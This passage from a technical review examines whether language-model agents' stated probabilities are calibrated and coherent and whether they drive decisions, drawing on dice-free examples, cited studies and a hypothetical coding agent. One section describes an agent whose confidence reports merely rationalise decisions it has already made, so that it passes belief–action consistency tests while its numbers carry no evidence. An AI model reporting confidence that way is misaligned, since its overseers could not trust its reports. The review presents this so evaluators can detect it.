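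Recalibrating the probabilities did not restore sufficiency. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the action appeared to carry more extra information after recalibration than before, with increases ranging from slight to large. This may be partly because the recalibration method merges neighbouring probabilities into one value, which loses some of the information that separated them.

Monotonicity held up better. The margin was reliably positive in nine combinations, reliably negative in one (Llama on fever), and compatible with zero in the other six. A model can do well on one condition and badly on the other. On infant colic, Llama had the largest margin of all, at 0.27, but by the statistical test its actions also carried the most extra information. Its stated probabilities were clearly related to its choices, yet they left out much of what those choices revealed.

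The diabetes results are hard to interpret. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's action added nothing to the prediction and its margin was zero, as one would expect if the model made nearly the same choice for every patient. An agent that always defers can't violate either condition, so an evaluator should check that the actions vary before concluding that the agent passed.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

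Yamin and colleagues treat the stated probability as the belief itself. Smolin and Wilder, in September 2026, treated it as one noisy measurement of the belief, alongside the model's other answers. Their statistical model gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1. Stated probabilities scatter around z, and the chance P of saying yes to a decision depends on z through

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z)),

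with β above zero, so that a higher belief always makes a yes more likely. The values of α and β are specific to each question. With β = 2 and α = 2.77, for example, a model says yes 17% of the time at z = 0.1, half the time at 0.2 and 80% of the time at 0.33. Its threshold is therefore 0.2. A larger β would make the switch sharper.

Three of the 16 questions were about how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, in words or as a range. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. The other 12 were the same decision framed in three ways, each at four threshold levels. At one level, the agent was told either to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, or that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless screening, or that a bet gains four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. All three imply a threshold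 of 0.2 for an agent that maximizes expected value.

After fitting α and β on most of the cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for each remaining case from some of the answers and predicted the others. For the strongest models, this also worked for a way of presenting the choice, and for a whole domain, that they had left out of the fitting. A single number per case therefore explains much of what these models do. Giving each case a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, which suggests that the models' choices in these tasks did not depend heavily on another quantity that varied between cases, such as how much harm an error would do to a particular patient.

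The most useful result in practice is that, for the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so asking 15 more questions would add little. Smolin and Wilder measured predictive power as how far a prediction exceeded chance, which ranks half of all pairs correctly. For example, if the other answers together rank 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranks 87%, it recovers 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the belief, and the belief itself predicted less.

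Weaker models also changed their thresholds depending on how the decision was framed. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision framed differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may still have a degree of belief that affects all their answers, but may not represent it as a probability and then apply the stated rule to it. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and framing had little effect on its decisions.

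These results look much better than those with RiskEval and with bets against a market price, but the tasks were easier in some respects. The instructed thresholds ran only from 5% to 33%, so no model had to decline to act at a probability of 80%. The models judged facts about patients, players and experiments rather than their own chances of success, and every decision prompt asked them to reason first and then choose between two options. It is an open question whether the strongest models would also decline to act just below a threshold of 90%.

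Smolin and Wilder also tested sufficiency, by measuring how strongly decisions and outcomes remained related for a given inferred belief, as a share of how common the outcome was. The coding agent with the 0.7 fixes would score 14%, and the capable models averaged less than 5%. Their test is more lenient than the one by Yamin and colleagues, because they inferred the belief from all the answers, including the decision under test. The belief therefore already includes some of the decision's information about the outcome.

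### Probabilities that contradict each other

An agent can act faithfully on each of its probabilities even though the probabilities contradict each other. Suppose the coding agent thinks a fault has an even chance of coming from the database. It gives its fix a 0.9 probability of working if so and 0.5 if not. By the law of iterated expectation, its overall probability should be the weighted average,

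0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

If it says 0.85, its probabilities are incoherent, whatever it then does and whether or not the fix works.

Yamin and colleagues ran this test on their diagnosis tasks. They asked each model for the probability of disease, the probability of each value of a further patient attribute, and the probability of disease given each value. The models' probability of disease typically differed from the weighted average of the conditional probabilities by substantially more than that of a conventional predictor trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently best, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. Evaluators therefore need to test separately whether an agent's probabilities are coherent and whether it acts on them.

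Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a profit against someone whose probabilities are inconsistent. They gave 15 models the past 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return, with each question in a separate session. In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in the lower of two neighbouring ranges, 0.3833 to a return in the upper one, and 0.8167 to a return in either, although the first two add up to 0.7833. Someone who bought a third of a ticket on each range and sold a third of a ticket on the combined range would gain 0.0111 whatever the stock did. The measure is the largest such guaranteed profit per dollar staked, computed over all 14 questions. It also equals the amount by which the probabilities must move to become coherent. Here, raising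 the first two and lowering the third by 0.0111 each would be enough.

The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. For GPT-OSS-120B, the profit fell almost to zero when the researchers asked all 14 questions at once, which shows that the model could make its answers consistent when it answered them together. Irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made its probabilities less coherent. Averaging five repetitions helped little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases.

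This measure doesn't require knowing outcomes, so an evaluator can use it on forecasts about events ten years away. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), in which Andrews first proposed using it on language models, treats it as a complement to calibration rather than a replacement. Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate, as when a forecaster is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is nearly always wrong.

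### Updating on new evidence

Agents gather evidence as they work, so their probabilities should also fit together over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, philosophers have extended the betting argument to rules for how beliefs should change. The standard rule is Bayes' theorem. If p₁ is the probability before the evidence E, the probability afterwards should be

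p₂* = P(E | true) p₁ / [P(E | true) p₁ + P(E | false)(1 − p₁)].

For example, if a patient has a 0.3 probability of diabetes, and a test result has a probability of 0.6 in diabetics and 0.2 in others, the probability of diabetes after that result should be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14) = 0.56.

Pal and colleagues, who found that models often bet against their own forecasts, also tested how models update their probabilities. They showed each model a random part of a patient's measurements, asked how likely the patient was to have diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used those answers to calculate what the second probability should have been. The mean squared gap between the stated and calculated probabilities ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which corresponds to typical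 gaps of about 0.24 and 0.50.

Some of the gap may come from the calculated probability, since it is hard to say how likely a particular set of measurements is. But for the six models other than GPT-4o, the calculated probability predicted the real diagnosis better than the stated one did. Even the probability from before the new measurements did better, so the measurements made these models' stated probabilities worse. The format probably contributed, because the models had to answer with a single letter, T or F, without reasoning, and the researchers read the probability from that token. The result may not apply to agents that reason before they answer.

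Poker requires a player to learn from an opponent's actions as well as from the cards. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 beliefs about the opponent's hand from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player games. They compared these beliefs with two calculations, one based on the cards alone and one that also used the opponent's betting. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the betting. It gave the weakest hands a probability of 17%, against 66% in the fuller calculation. Its beliefs changed during play by three to six times as much as they should have, and the changes had almost no relation to the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). The fuller calculation depends on how the opponent is assumed to play, so some of the disagreement could be about strategy, and the study tested only one fairly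 old model.

Belief updating may improve with capability, as the link between belief and behaviour did in Smolin and Wilder's study. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models from five families that had been trained only to predict text, and found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

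A coherent agent should also not change its mind in a predictable direction when it has learned nothing new. *From Drift to Coherence* tests this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question many times in a row without giving it new evidence. The model's probabilities drifted over the early answers and then settled. Training the model to be consistent from the start substantially reduced the drift without lowering accuracy.

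### Calibration and coherence

CoherenceBench, presented at workshops of the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests several kinds of coherence together with calibration and discrimination. One of its tests uses questions that need two steps, such as "What is the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born?" Anyone who answers this correctly has also given the right answer to the easier question "What is the capital of Poland?", so confidence should never be higher on the harder question than on the easier one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, which describes the tests in detail, reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model broke this rule on 31% of questions. The test measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. Sampling error accounts for some of the violations, since a share of 16 answers has a standard error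 of up to 0.125 and the test counts any excess, however small.

Stated confidence broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions, but mainly because it was nearly always close to 1, which leaves little room for one figure to exceed another. The same near-certainty made it fail another test badly. The model's confidence in all the different answers it gave to one question should add up to 1, but the total was off by 5.1 on average.

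Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, conclude that calibration and coherence are unrelated, because common ways of improving calibration left coherence violations unchanged. Their detailed results are more mixed. Asking Llama-3-8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. It also brought the model's confidence in two-step questions closer to the product of its confidence in the steps, lowering the average gap from 0.244 to 0.144. But the model remained just as sensitive to rewording. Andrews and Sarkar found that models with more coherent forecasts also had better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The two properties are distinct, since a constant forecast can be calibrated and a dogmatic one can be coherent, but they may well improve together as models get better.

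Matta and colleagues also trained a model directly for coherence, with a method called Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation. It penalizes the model whenever a bettor could make a guaranteed profit from its probabilities on questions linked by any of four kinds of logical relation. The trained model was more coherent than one trained on the Brier score, on both the kinds of question used in training and other kinds. The penalty does not depend on which answers are right, so a model could in principle avoid it with probabilities that are consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts. Developers who use this method should keep a proper score, such as the Brier score, alongside it.

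## Whether confidence drives the decision inside the model

Suppose the coding agent deploys nearly every fix it rates at 0.9 and asks a person about nearly every fix it rates at 0.6. It may deploy because it is confident. Another factor, such as how short and familiar the fix looks, may raise both the stated probability and the agent's readiness to deploy. Or the agent may decide to deploy first and then state a probability that fits the decision. A test that compares stated probabilities with actions gives the same result in all three cases, but correcting the agent's confidence would probably correct its decisions only in the first case.

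Statistical controls can rule out particular common causes, such as the length of the fix, but never all of them. A better test is to change the agent's confidence while keeping the task the same, and see whether the decision changes too. With an open model, researchers can attempt this by activation steering. They record the model's activations h on cases where its confidence is high and on cases where it is low, and subtract one average from the other:

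v = mean(h, high confidence) − mean(h, low confidence).

While the model processes a new case, researchers replace the activations h at one layer with h + αv, where v is the confidence vector. If confidence guides the decision, a positive α should make the model act more often and a negative α less often.

### Four phases of declining to answer

Kumaran and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) studied whether a model's confidence drives its decision to answer or decline, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The study had four phases. In phase 1, the models had to answer, and the researchers measured their confidence in the chosen option, mainly from recalibrated token probabilities. In phase 2, the models could also decline to answer. In phase 3, the researchers steered the models' activations, and in phase 4, they told the models what confidence threshold to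 use.

GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions in phase 2, and its accuracy on those it answered was 69%, compared with 64% on all questions in phase 1. Its phase 1 confidence predicted which questions it would decline. The effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily a search of Wikipedia found related text. The researchers fitted the curve

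P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bc))),

where c is the confidence. The model declines half the time at c = −a/b, which serves as its implicit threshold. They put this at 77% for GPT-4o. The exact figure is doubtful, because the coefficients they report for confidence alone (a = 2.75, b = −4.87) give 56%, and question difficulty, the other variable in their fit, made little difference. The thresholds for Gemma 3 27B and a large DeepSeek model were 38% and 74%.

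These thresholds partly reflect a warning in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The researchers also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the questions, so the results describe only models that are willing to decline.

In phase 3, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions that they had not used to build the vector. The model declined about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering. Steering therefore greatly changed how often the model answered but made it only slightly better at choosing which questions to answer.

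The experiment establishes that the vector, a direction in Gemma's activations, controls whether the model answers, but it is weaker evidence that the vector represents confidence. The researchers built the vector by contrasting cases where the best answer was much more probable than declining with cases where the two were close in probability. The prompt already included the option to decline, so the vector may represent the choice to answer or decline instead of confidence in the answer. A further analysis attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving from declining to the answers and 26% to a change in how the model acted at a given confidence. But the model always picks its most probable option, so shifting probability away from declining is almost the same as deciding to answer.

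### Telling the model what threshold to use

In phase 4, the prompt instructed the model to judge its confidence silently, answer if this was above a threshold, and otherwise ask for help. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. All the models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, and less often when their phase 1 confidence was higher. The table shows how closely three of them followed the rule.

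| Model | Points of threshold offset by one point of confidence | Threshold at which it declines half the time, at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Following the rule exactly | 1 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 1.05 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% |

GPT-4o was far too cautious at 80% confidence, and it switched from answering to declining only gradually. Raising the threshold from 46% to 77% increased its chance of declining from 50% to 73%.

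Phase 4 changed the threshold and only measured confidence, so it is not a second causal test of confidence. It shows that the instruction and the confidence combine roughly as they would if the model compared the two. The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma almost never declined until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it decline most often at a threshold of 100%. The models in RiskEval, which barely responded to larger penalties, had to work out the threshold themselves.

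### Evidence or commitment

Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence. Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but adding it to token probabilities improved predictions of which questions a model would decline. This suggests that stated confidence reflects something that matters to the decision to decline but has little to do with whether the answer is right.

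*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up from June 2026, examined this directly. In its experiments, a model first answers a question. A separate prompt then asks how confident it is in that answer, without mentioning that it can later decline to give it. Finally, the model sees its answer again and chooses whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The study computes two AUROCs for each measure of confidence, one for predicting this decision and one for predicting whether the answer is right. The table gives both for four models answering without reasoning, on multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions.

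| Model | Stated number: decision | Stated number: correctness | Token probability: decision | Token probability: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Confidence stated as a number predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in every row. Over this set and a harder one, the median difference was 0.20 for confidence stated in numbers, 0.13 for confidence stated in words, and 0.02 for token probabilities. The difference for token probabilities was larger for GPT-4o and Gemma 3 on SimpleQA. In four reasoning models tested on four sets of questions, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16.

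### Could the decision simply be a cut-off on confidence?

The two AUROCs can differ without any special link between confidence and commitment. In the earlier example of ten fixes, the agent gave five a probability of 0.9 and five a probability of 0.3, and the AUROC for predicting success was 0.71. If the agent deploys exactly the fixes it rates at 0.9, its confidence predicts deployment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The difference is 0.29, even though the agent's confidence may be only an honest, imperfect estimate of success.

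Kumaran tries to rule out this explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can account for. The analysis uses a linear regression to predict stated confidence from token probability, then keeps the remainder. Suppose answers with a token probability of 0.7 usually have a stated confidence of 0.8. One of these answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 then has a remainder of +0.1, and one with a stated confidence of 0.7 has a remainder of −0.1. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder is noise and should predict neither the decision nor correctness. If stated confidence also contains a readiness to commit, the remainder should predict the decision but not correctness.

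The results fit the second prediction. The part of verbally stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. The part of the token probabilities that stated confidence did not explain predicted both, with AUROCs of 0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness.

But if the model applies its cut-off to the noisy estimate, the noise also affects the decision. Suppose the right estimate for each of two fixes is 0.8, which is also the cut-off, but random error makes the agent's estimates 0.85 and 0.75. It deploys the first fix and asks about the second. The remainders, +0.05 and −0.05, predict the decisions perfectly but are unrelated to whether the fixes work. A plain cut-off can therefore produce the observed pattern if the same error affects both the report and the later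 decision.

In some cases, the remainder (stated confidence minus the confidence predicted from token probability) predicted correctness worse than chance, and Kumaran takes this as further evidence against the rival account. The method itself can produce part of this effect. On the harder questions, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 in over 98% of its numerical replies. When stated confidence is almost constant, subtracting a prediction that rises with token probability leaves a remainder that falls as token probability rises, so the remainder will rank right answers below wrong ones. Gemma 4's remainder had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness.

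The two accounts are hard to tell apart because a persistent error that raises both a model's stated confidence and its willingness to answer has the same effects as a readiness to commit. On either account, part of the stated confidence predicts what the model will do but not whether it is right.

Evidence from inside the models supports a link between confidence and commitment to an answer. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after it answered, before any prompt had mentioned declining. The probes predicted whether the model would later decline with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the AUROC for the decision was 0.68, so most of the information about the decision appeared once the model had processed the options and its answer.

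The study then steered Gemma 4 with a vector built from cases of high and low stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with a similar vector for token probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model decline more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model declined only about 15% of questions without steering. The vector was built from activations recorded before the model had the option to decline, so it can't simply represent that option, as the vector in the earlier study might. But it may well represent readiness to commit to an answer, so the result does not show that an estimate of correctness drives the decision.

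### Consistency without evidence

An agent can therefore score well on belief–action consistency because its confidence report reflects a decision it has already made. Suppose the coding agent favours short fixes. It rates every short fix at 0.9 and deploys it, and rates every long fix at 0.6 and asks a person. With a threshold of 0.8, all its decisions are consistent with its stated probabilities. It also passes both tests by Yamin and colleagues, because it deploys more often at the higher probability and its action adds no information beyond the stated probability. But if short and long fixes both work 75% of the time, the stated probability doesn't help predict which fixes will work, and at λ = 4 the agent loses an average of 0.25 on each fix it deploys.

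This interpretation could apply to the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, in which models' choices closely followed their stated chances of success. An evaluator can check for the problem by computing the AUROC of stated confidence for both the action and the outcome. An AUROC near 0.5 for the outcome is the warning sign, because the agent is then acting consistently on a number that contains almost no evidence about whether it will succeed. A higher AUROC for the action than for the outcome is not a fault in itself, since any agent that applies a cut-off to its confidence will show this difference.

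### Splitting regret in a maze

The questions in these studies each required one choice. Okcu and colleagues instead followed a gpt-oss-20b agent through 3,194 moves over 200 runs in a maze experiment, to find out how much of its poor play came from uncertainty about the state of the maze and how much from moves that didn't fit its beliefs.

With q(s) again the agent's probability for each state and V(s, a) the value of action a in it, the expected regret of taking action a₀ is what the agent loses on average compared with one that knows the state:

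Δ = Σₛ q(s) maxₐ V(s, a) − Σₛ q(s) V(s, a₀).

This is the sum of two parts. One is the expected value of perfect information, I, which is the cost of not knowing the state. The other is the belief–action gap,

R = maxₐ Σₛ q(s) V(s, a) − Σₛ q(s) V(s, a₀),

which is the cost of not taking the best action given what the agent believes.

Suppose the coding agent gives a fault a 0.7 probability of coming from the database and 0.3 from the network. The right repair is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so the expected value is 0.3 for repairing the network, 0.7 for repairing the database, and 1 for knowing the cause before choosing. If the agent repairs the network, its expected regret is 0.7. Of this, 0.4 is the belief–action gap, which comes from not acting on what the agent already believes. The other 0.3 is the information value, which is the part of the regret that more logs could remove.

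In the maze, the researchers took q from probes on the model's activations. They inferred V from the model's moves by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that make the observed moves most probable. They did this separately for moves the model had to make immediately and moves it made after reasoning.

| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
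| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning reduced the belief–action gap by 43%, even though the decoded belief became less certain. Low entropy therefore does not show that an agent's actions fit its beliefs. For example, if the coding agent is certain that the database is at fault but repairs the network, its entropy is zero and its belief–action gap is 1, the largest possible here.

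The size of the improvement is less certain. The probes identified the model's exact position in 35% of new states before reasoning but only 13% after, so the rise in entropy may come from the probes reading the activations less accurately. A probe that reads beliefs as more uncertain than they are can also lower the belief–action gap by itself. If the probe had read the coding agent's belief as 0.5 for each cause, both repairs would have had the same expected value, and R would have been zero whichever repair the agent chose. The inferred values also predicted only 29% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

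Okcu and colleagues also intervened on the model's decisions, and changing the text had very different effects from changing the activations. When they combined the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model mostly followed the reasoning. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the decision that supplied the maze. Adding one sentence that called the model's second-choice move correct changed its preferred move in 62.5% of cases where it had given its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95, and in every case where that probability was below 0.7.

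Edits to the activations had little effect. A steering vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random vector of equal size. Replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision changed the move to match that decision in at most 20.8% of cases. Yet a predictor trained on activations from the same place estimated how settled the choice was with a rank correlation of 0.77. Part of this came from the length of the reasoning, since a baseline based on length reached 0.64. When an agent reasons in writing, its beliefs may affect its actions mainly through the text. Steering worked on Gemma when it had no written reasoning, which may explain some of the difference.

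### Games against an opponent

In games with hidden information, the best action depends on what a player believes about the opponent. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in three games: repeated two-choice games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a larger version of the card game Kuhn poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to find the one person who doesn't know a secret word. The researchers trained probes to predict hidden facts from each model's activations just before it acted, and also asked the model about those facts.

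The probes were more accurate than the models' statements for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the activations. An evaluator who relied only on the statements would therefore usually have underestimated the information available to the models.

The models did not always use the information they had. In the two-choice games, the best reply to the belief that the probe decoded earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, this reply would have captured 96% of the possible improvement over its own play, which covered only 34% of the distance from random choice to the best possible play. The models also did not fully use the beliefs they stated, and part of the problem was a preference for one action's letter over the other.

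Steering the activations towards a different belief about the opponent had a modest effect. In around 70% of the two-choice games, where chance would give 50%, it moved the model's choices closer to those the model made when that belief was true. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, it did so only about half the time. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, as adding text did in the maze, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

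The 95% figure needs careful interpretation because the model's activations may not have been needed to predict the opponent's strategy, the belief used in the payoff calculation. Sobotka and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on the raw history of the game, without the activations, and it did nearly as well as the probe, since counting the opponent's past moves gives a good estimate. The model clearly played worse than its information allowed, but it may never have worked out how often the opponent chose each move. In that case, it failed to form a belief rather than to act on one. For facts that require more calculation, such as the equilibrium strategies of a game, the simple predictor stayed near chance, so the activations seem to hold something that the model had computed.

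### What a probe can establish

A probe shows that the activations contain information the probe can extract. The model may not use that information, and the probe may have done some of the computation itself. Sobotka and colleagues define a belief as the most accurate information that a linear probe can extract when the model acts. By that definition, any gap between belief and action could be a gap between what the model could have known and what it did.

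Probes can also miss information that the model has. In 15 maze positions, Okcu and colleagues compared probes with direct questions about which neighbouring squares were walls. The model answered every question correctly, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the direction. Direct questions can instead overstate what the model used in its decision, because it may retrieve information when asked that it did not consider when it moved. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately. It may have had this information when it moved but not used it, or it may have retrieved it only when asked.

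Interventions can leave it unclear whether confidence drives a decision. A steering vector that changes decisions may carry something that accompanies confidence, such as a preference for answering. A comparison with a random vector of the same size is also essential, since any disturbance may alter some decisions. If steering has no effect, the confidence information may still matter, because the model could store it at another layer or in a form that adding one vector doesn't change.

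All these steering experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. With a commercial model, evaluators can still change the text if the provider lets them write part of the agent's reply. For example, they could replace "I am 90% sure this fix works" with "60%", leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and see whether the agent still deploys. This would test whether the written number affects the agent's decision, but not whether the agent's original number reflected its belief.

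## When good calibration does not give good decisions

Suppose two coding agents are given the same 100 fixes, of which 85 would work. Deploying a fix that works scores 1, deploying one that fails scores −9, and asking a person instead scores 0. The decision threshold is therefore 0.9, and each agent deploys a fix when it gives the fix at least that probability of working. Agent A gives every fix a probability of 0.85. Agent B gives 0.95 to 50 fixes, all of which would work, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 35 would work.

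| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.225 |
| Brier score | 0.1275 | 0.186 |
| Log score | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Earnings | 0 | 50 |

Agent A has the better ECE, Brier score and log score, but it earns nothing because its probability of 0.85 is below the 0.9 threshold for deploying. It is right not to deploy, since deploying all 100 fixes would lose 50. Agent B's large error is giving a probability of 0.3 to fixes that work 70% of the time. This error does not reduce its earnings here, because 0.3 and 0.7 are both below 0.9 and the agent would not deploy those fixes either way.

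### One threshold against all of them

The Brier score prefers agent A because it averages over every possible threshold, while a deployment has only one. To see this, take any threshold c and rescale the stakes so that a working fix is worth 1 − c and a failed one costs c. Their ratio is the one that makes c the threshold. An agent with probability p deploys when p is at least c. If the fix would fail, the agent loses c at every threshold below p and nothing at the others. Adding this up over all thresholds gives

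∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2.

If the fix would work, the agent misses out on 1 − c at every threshold c above p, which adds up to (1 − p)²/2. This is half the Brier penalty for a success, and the loss when the fix would fail is likewise half the penalty for a failure. The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss from bad decisions, with all thresholds between 0 and 1 counted equally. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces this result to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

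In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved more generally that essentially every proper score is a weighted average of such losses. The scores differ only in how much weight they give each threshold. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2, while the log score's weight at threshold c is proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99.

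The two agents' earnings at different stakes show where each one is better.

| Cost of a failure | Threshold | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 81 | 81 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 25 | 50 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 50 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Agent A does better at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, agent B does better from 0.7 to 0.95, and they are equal elsewhere. Agent A's lead is large enough to give it the better average across thresholds, but it is irrelevant to a deployer who loses nine times as much from a failure as they gain from a success, because that deployer's threshold is 0.9. Agent A also has the better log score, even though the log score puts more weight on high thresholds.

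A deployer who knows roughly what the stakes are can use different weights. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes this for medical risk models, where doctors often know that missing a disease is worse than a needless test. If our deployer expects thresholds between 0.8 and 0.95 and weights only those, the average loss is 0.098 for agent A and 0.044 for agent B, which correctly ranks B ahead of A. But such a score ignores everything outside the range, so agent B could lower its 0.3 to 0.01 without changing its score.

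Recalibration also ranks the agents correctly. If agent B's forecasts of 0.95 and 0.3 become 1 and 0.7, its Brier score falls to 0.105, and it earns at least as much as agent A at every threshold. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) gives a way to interpret the skill that remains after recalibration. The Brier skill score of a perfectly recalibrated forecast is the share of successes acted on minus the share of failures acted on, averaged over evenly spread thresholds. This score is 0.18 for agent B and zero for agent A, which never treats a success differently from a failure.

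### Guarantees for a stated set of decisions

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that if a forecast is calibrated, people who act on it can't earn more by reinterpreting its numbers than by taking them at face value. This holds for Agent A's forecasts. Someone who knows only that a fix has a 0.85 probability of working can do no better than to leave it alone when a failure means a loss of 9.

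Calibration does not guarantee how much a user can earn by acting on a forecast. Even a forecaster that always reports the base rate is calibrated, as *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) points out. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) shows that a calibrated forecast can also be worth far more to one user than to another. Agent A earns 70 for a deployer who loses 1 per failure, but nothing for one who loses 9 per failure.

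*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) measures calibration error by the payoff that people lose when they trust the forecasts. With agent B, a deployer whose failures cost 9 loses nothing by trusting them. A deployer whose failures cost 1 earns 50 by trusting them but could earn 70 by treating 0.3 as 0.7, so the loss is 20. The paper's Calibration Decision Loss is the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs in a fixed range. If it is small, anyone with payoffs in that range loses little by trusting the forecasts. It is hard to estimate because an evaluator has only a sample of forecasts and outcomes, and *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) treats the difficulty of such an audit as a central problem. Finding the largest loss over all decisions requires good estimates of the success rate at every stated probability, which few sets of agent runs can provide.

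Decision calibration is a weaker requirement, which *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced as a guarantee for a list of decisions that the forecaster announces in advance. For a single threshold, the forecasts must be right on average across the cases where the agent deploys, and also across the cases where it asks. Suppose an agent gives 0.92 to 50 fixes, of which 49 work, and 0.98 to another 50, of which 46 work. The two probabilities are swapped, but at a threshold of 0.9 the agent deploys all 100 fixes with an average probability of 0.95, and 95 of them work. The deployer earns 50, as the forecasts imply.

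*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that a user who knows only that the forecasts pass this test, and who plans for the worst case consistent with that, should still act as if the forecasts were correct. One forecaster can serve several decisions at once if it passes the test for each.

However, the guarantee covers only the cases on the list. If the loss from a failure rises from 9 to 19, the threshold becomes 0.95 and the same agent deploys only the fixes it rated 0.98. The forecasts imply a net gain of 30, but 46 successes and 4 failures produce a net loss of 30. A deployer who moves an agent from a test system to a payment system therefore has to check it again.

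Agent A passes all of these tests. Agent B makes every decision correctly but fails decision calibration at 0.9, because it states 0.95 where it should state 1, and 0.3 where it should state 0.7. The tests detect misleading probabilities but not uninformative ones, which the deployer can find only by comparing what the agent earns with what a simple fallback, such as asking every time, would earn.

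### Committing to questions nobody can answer

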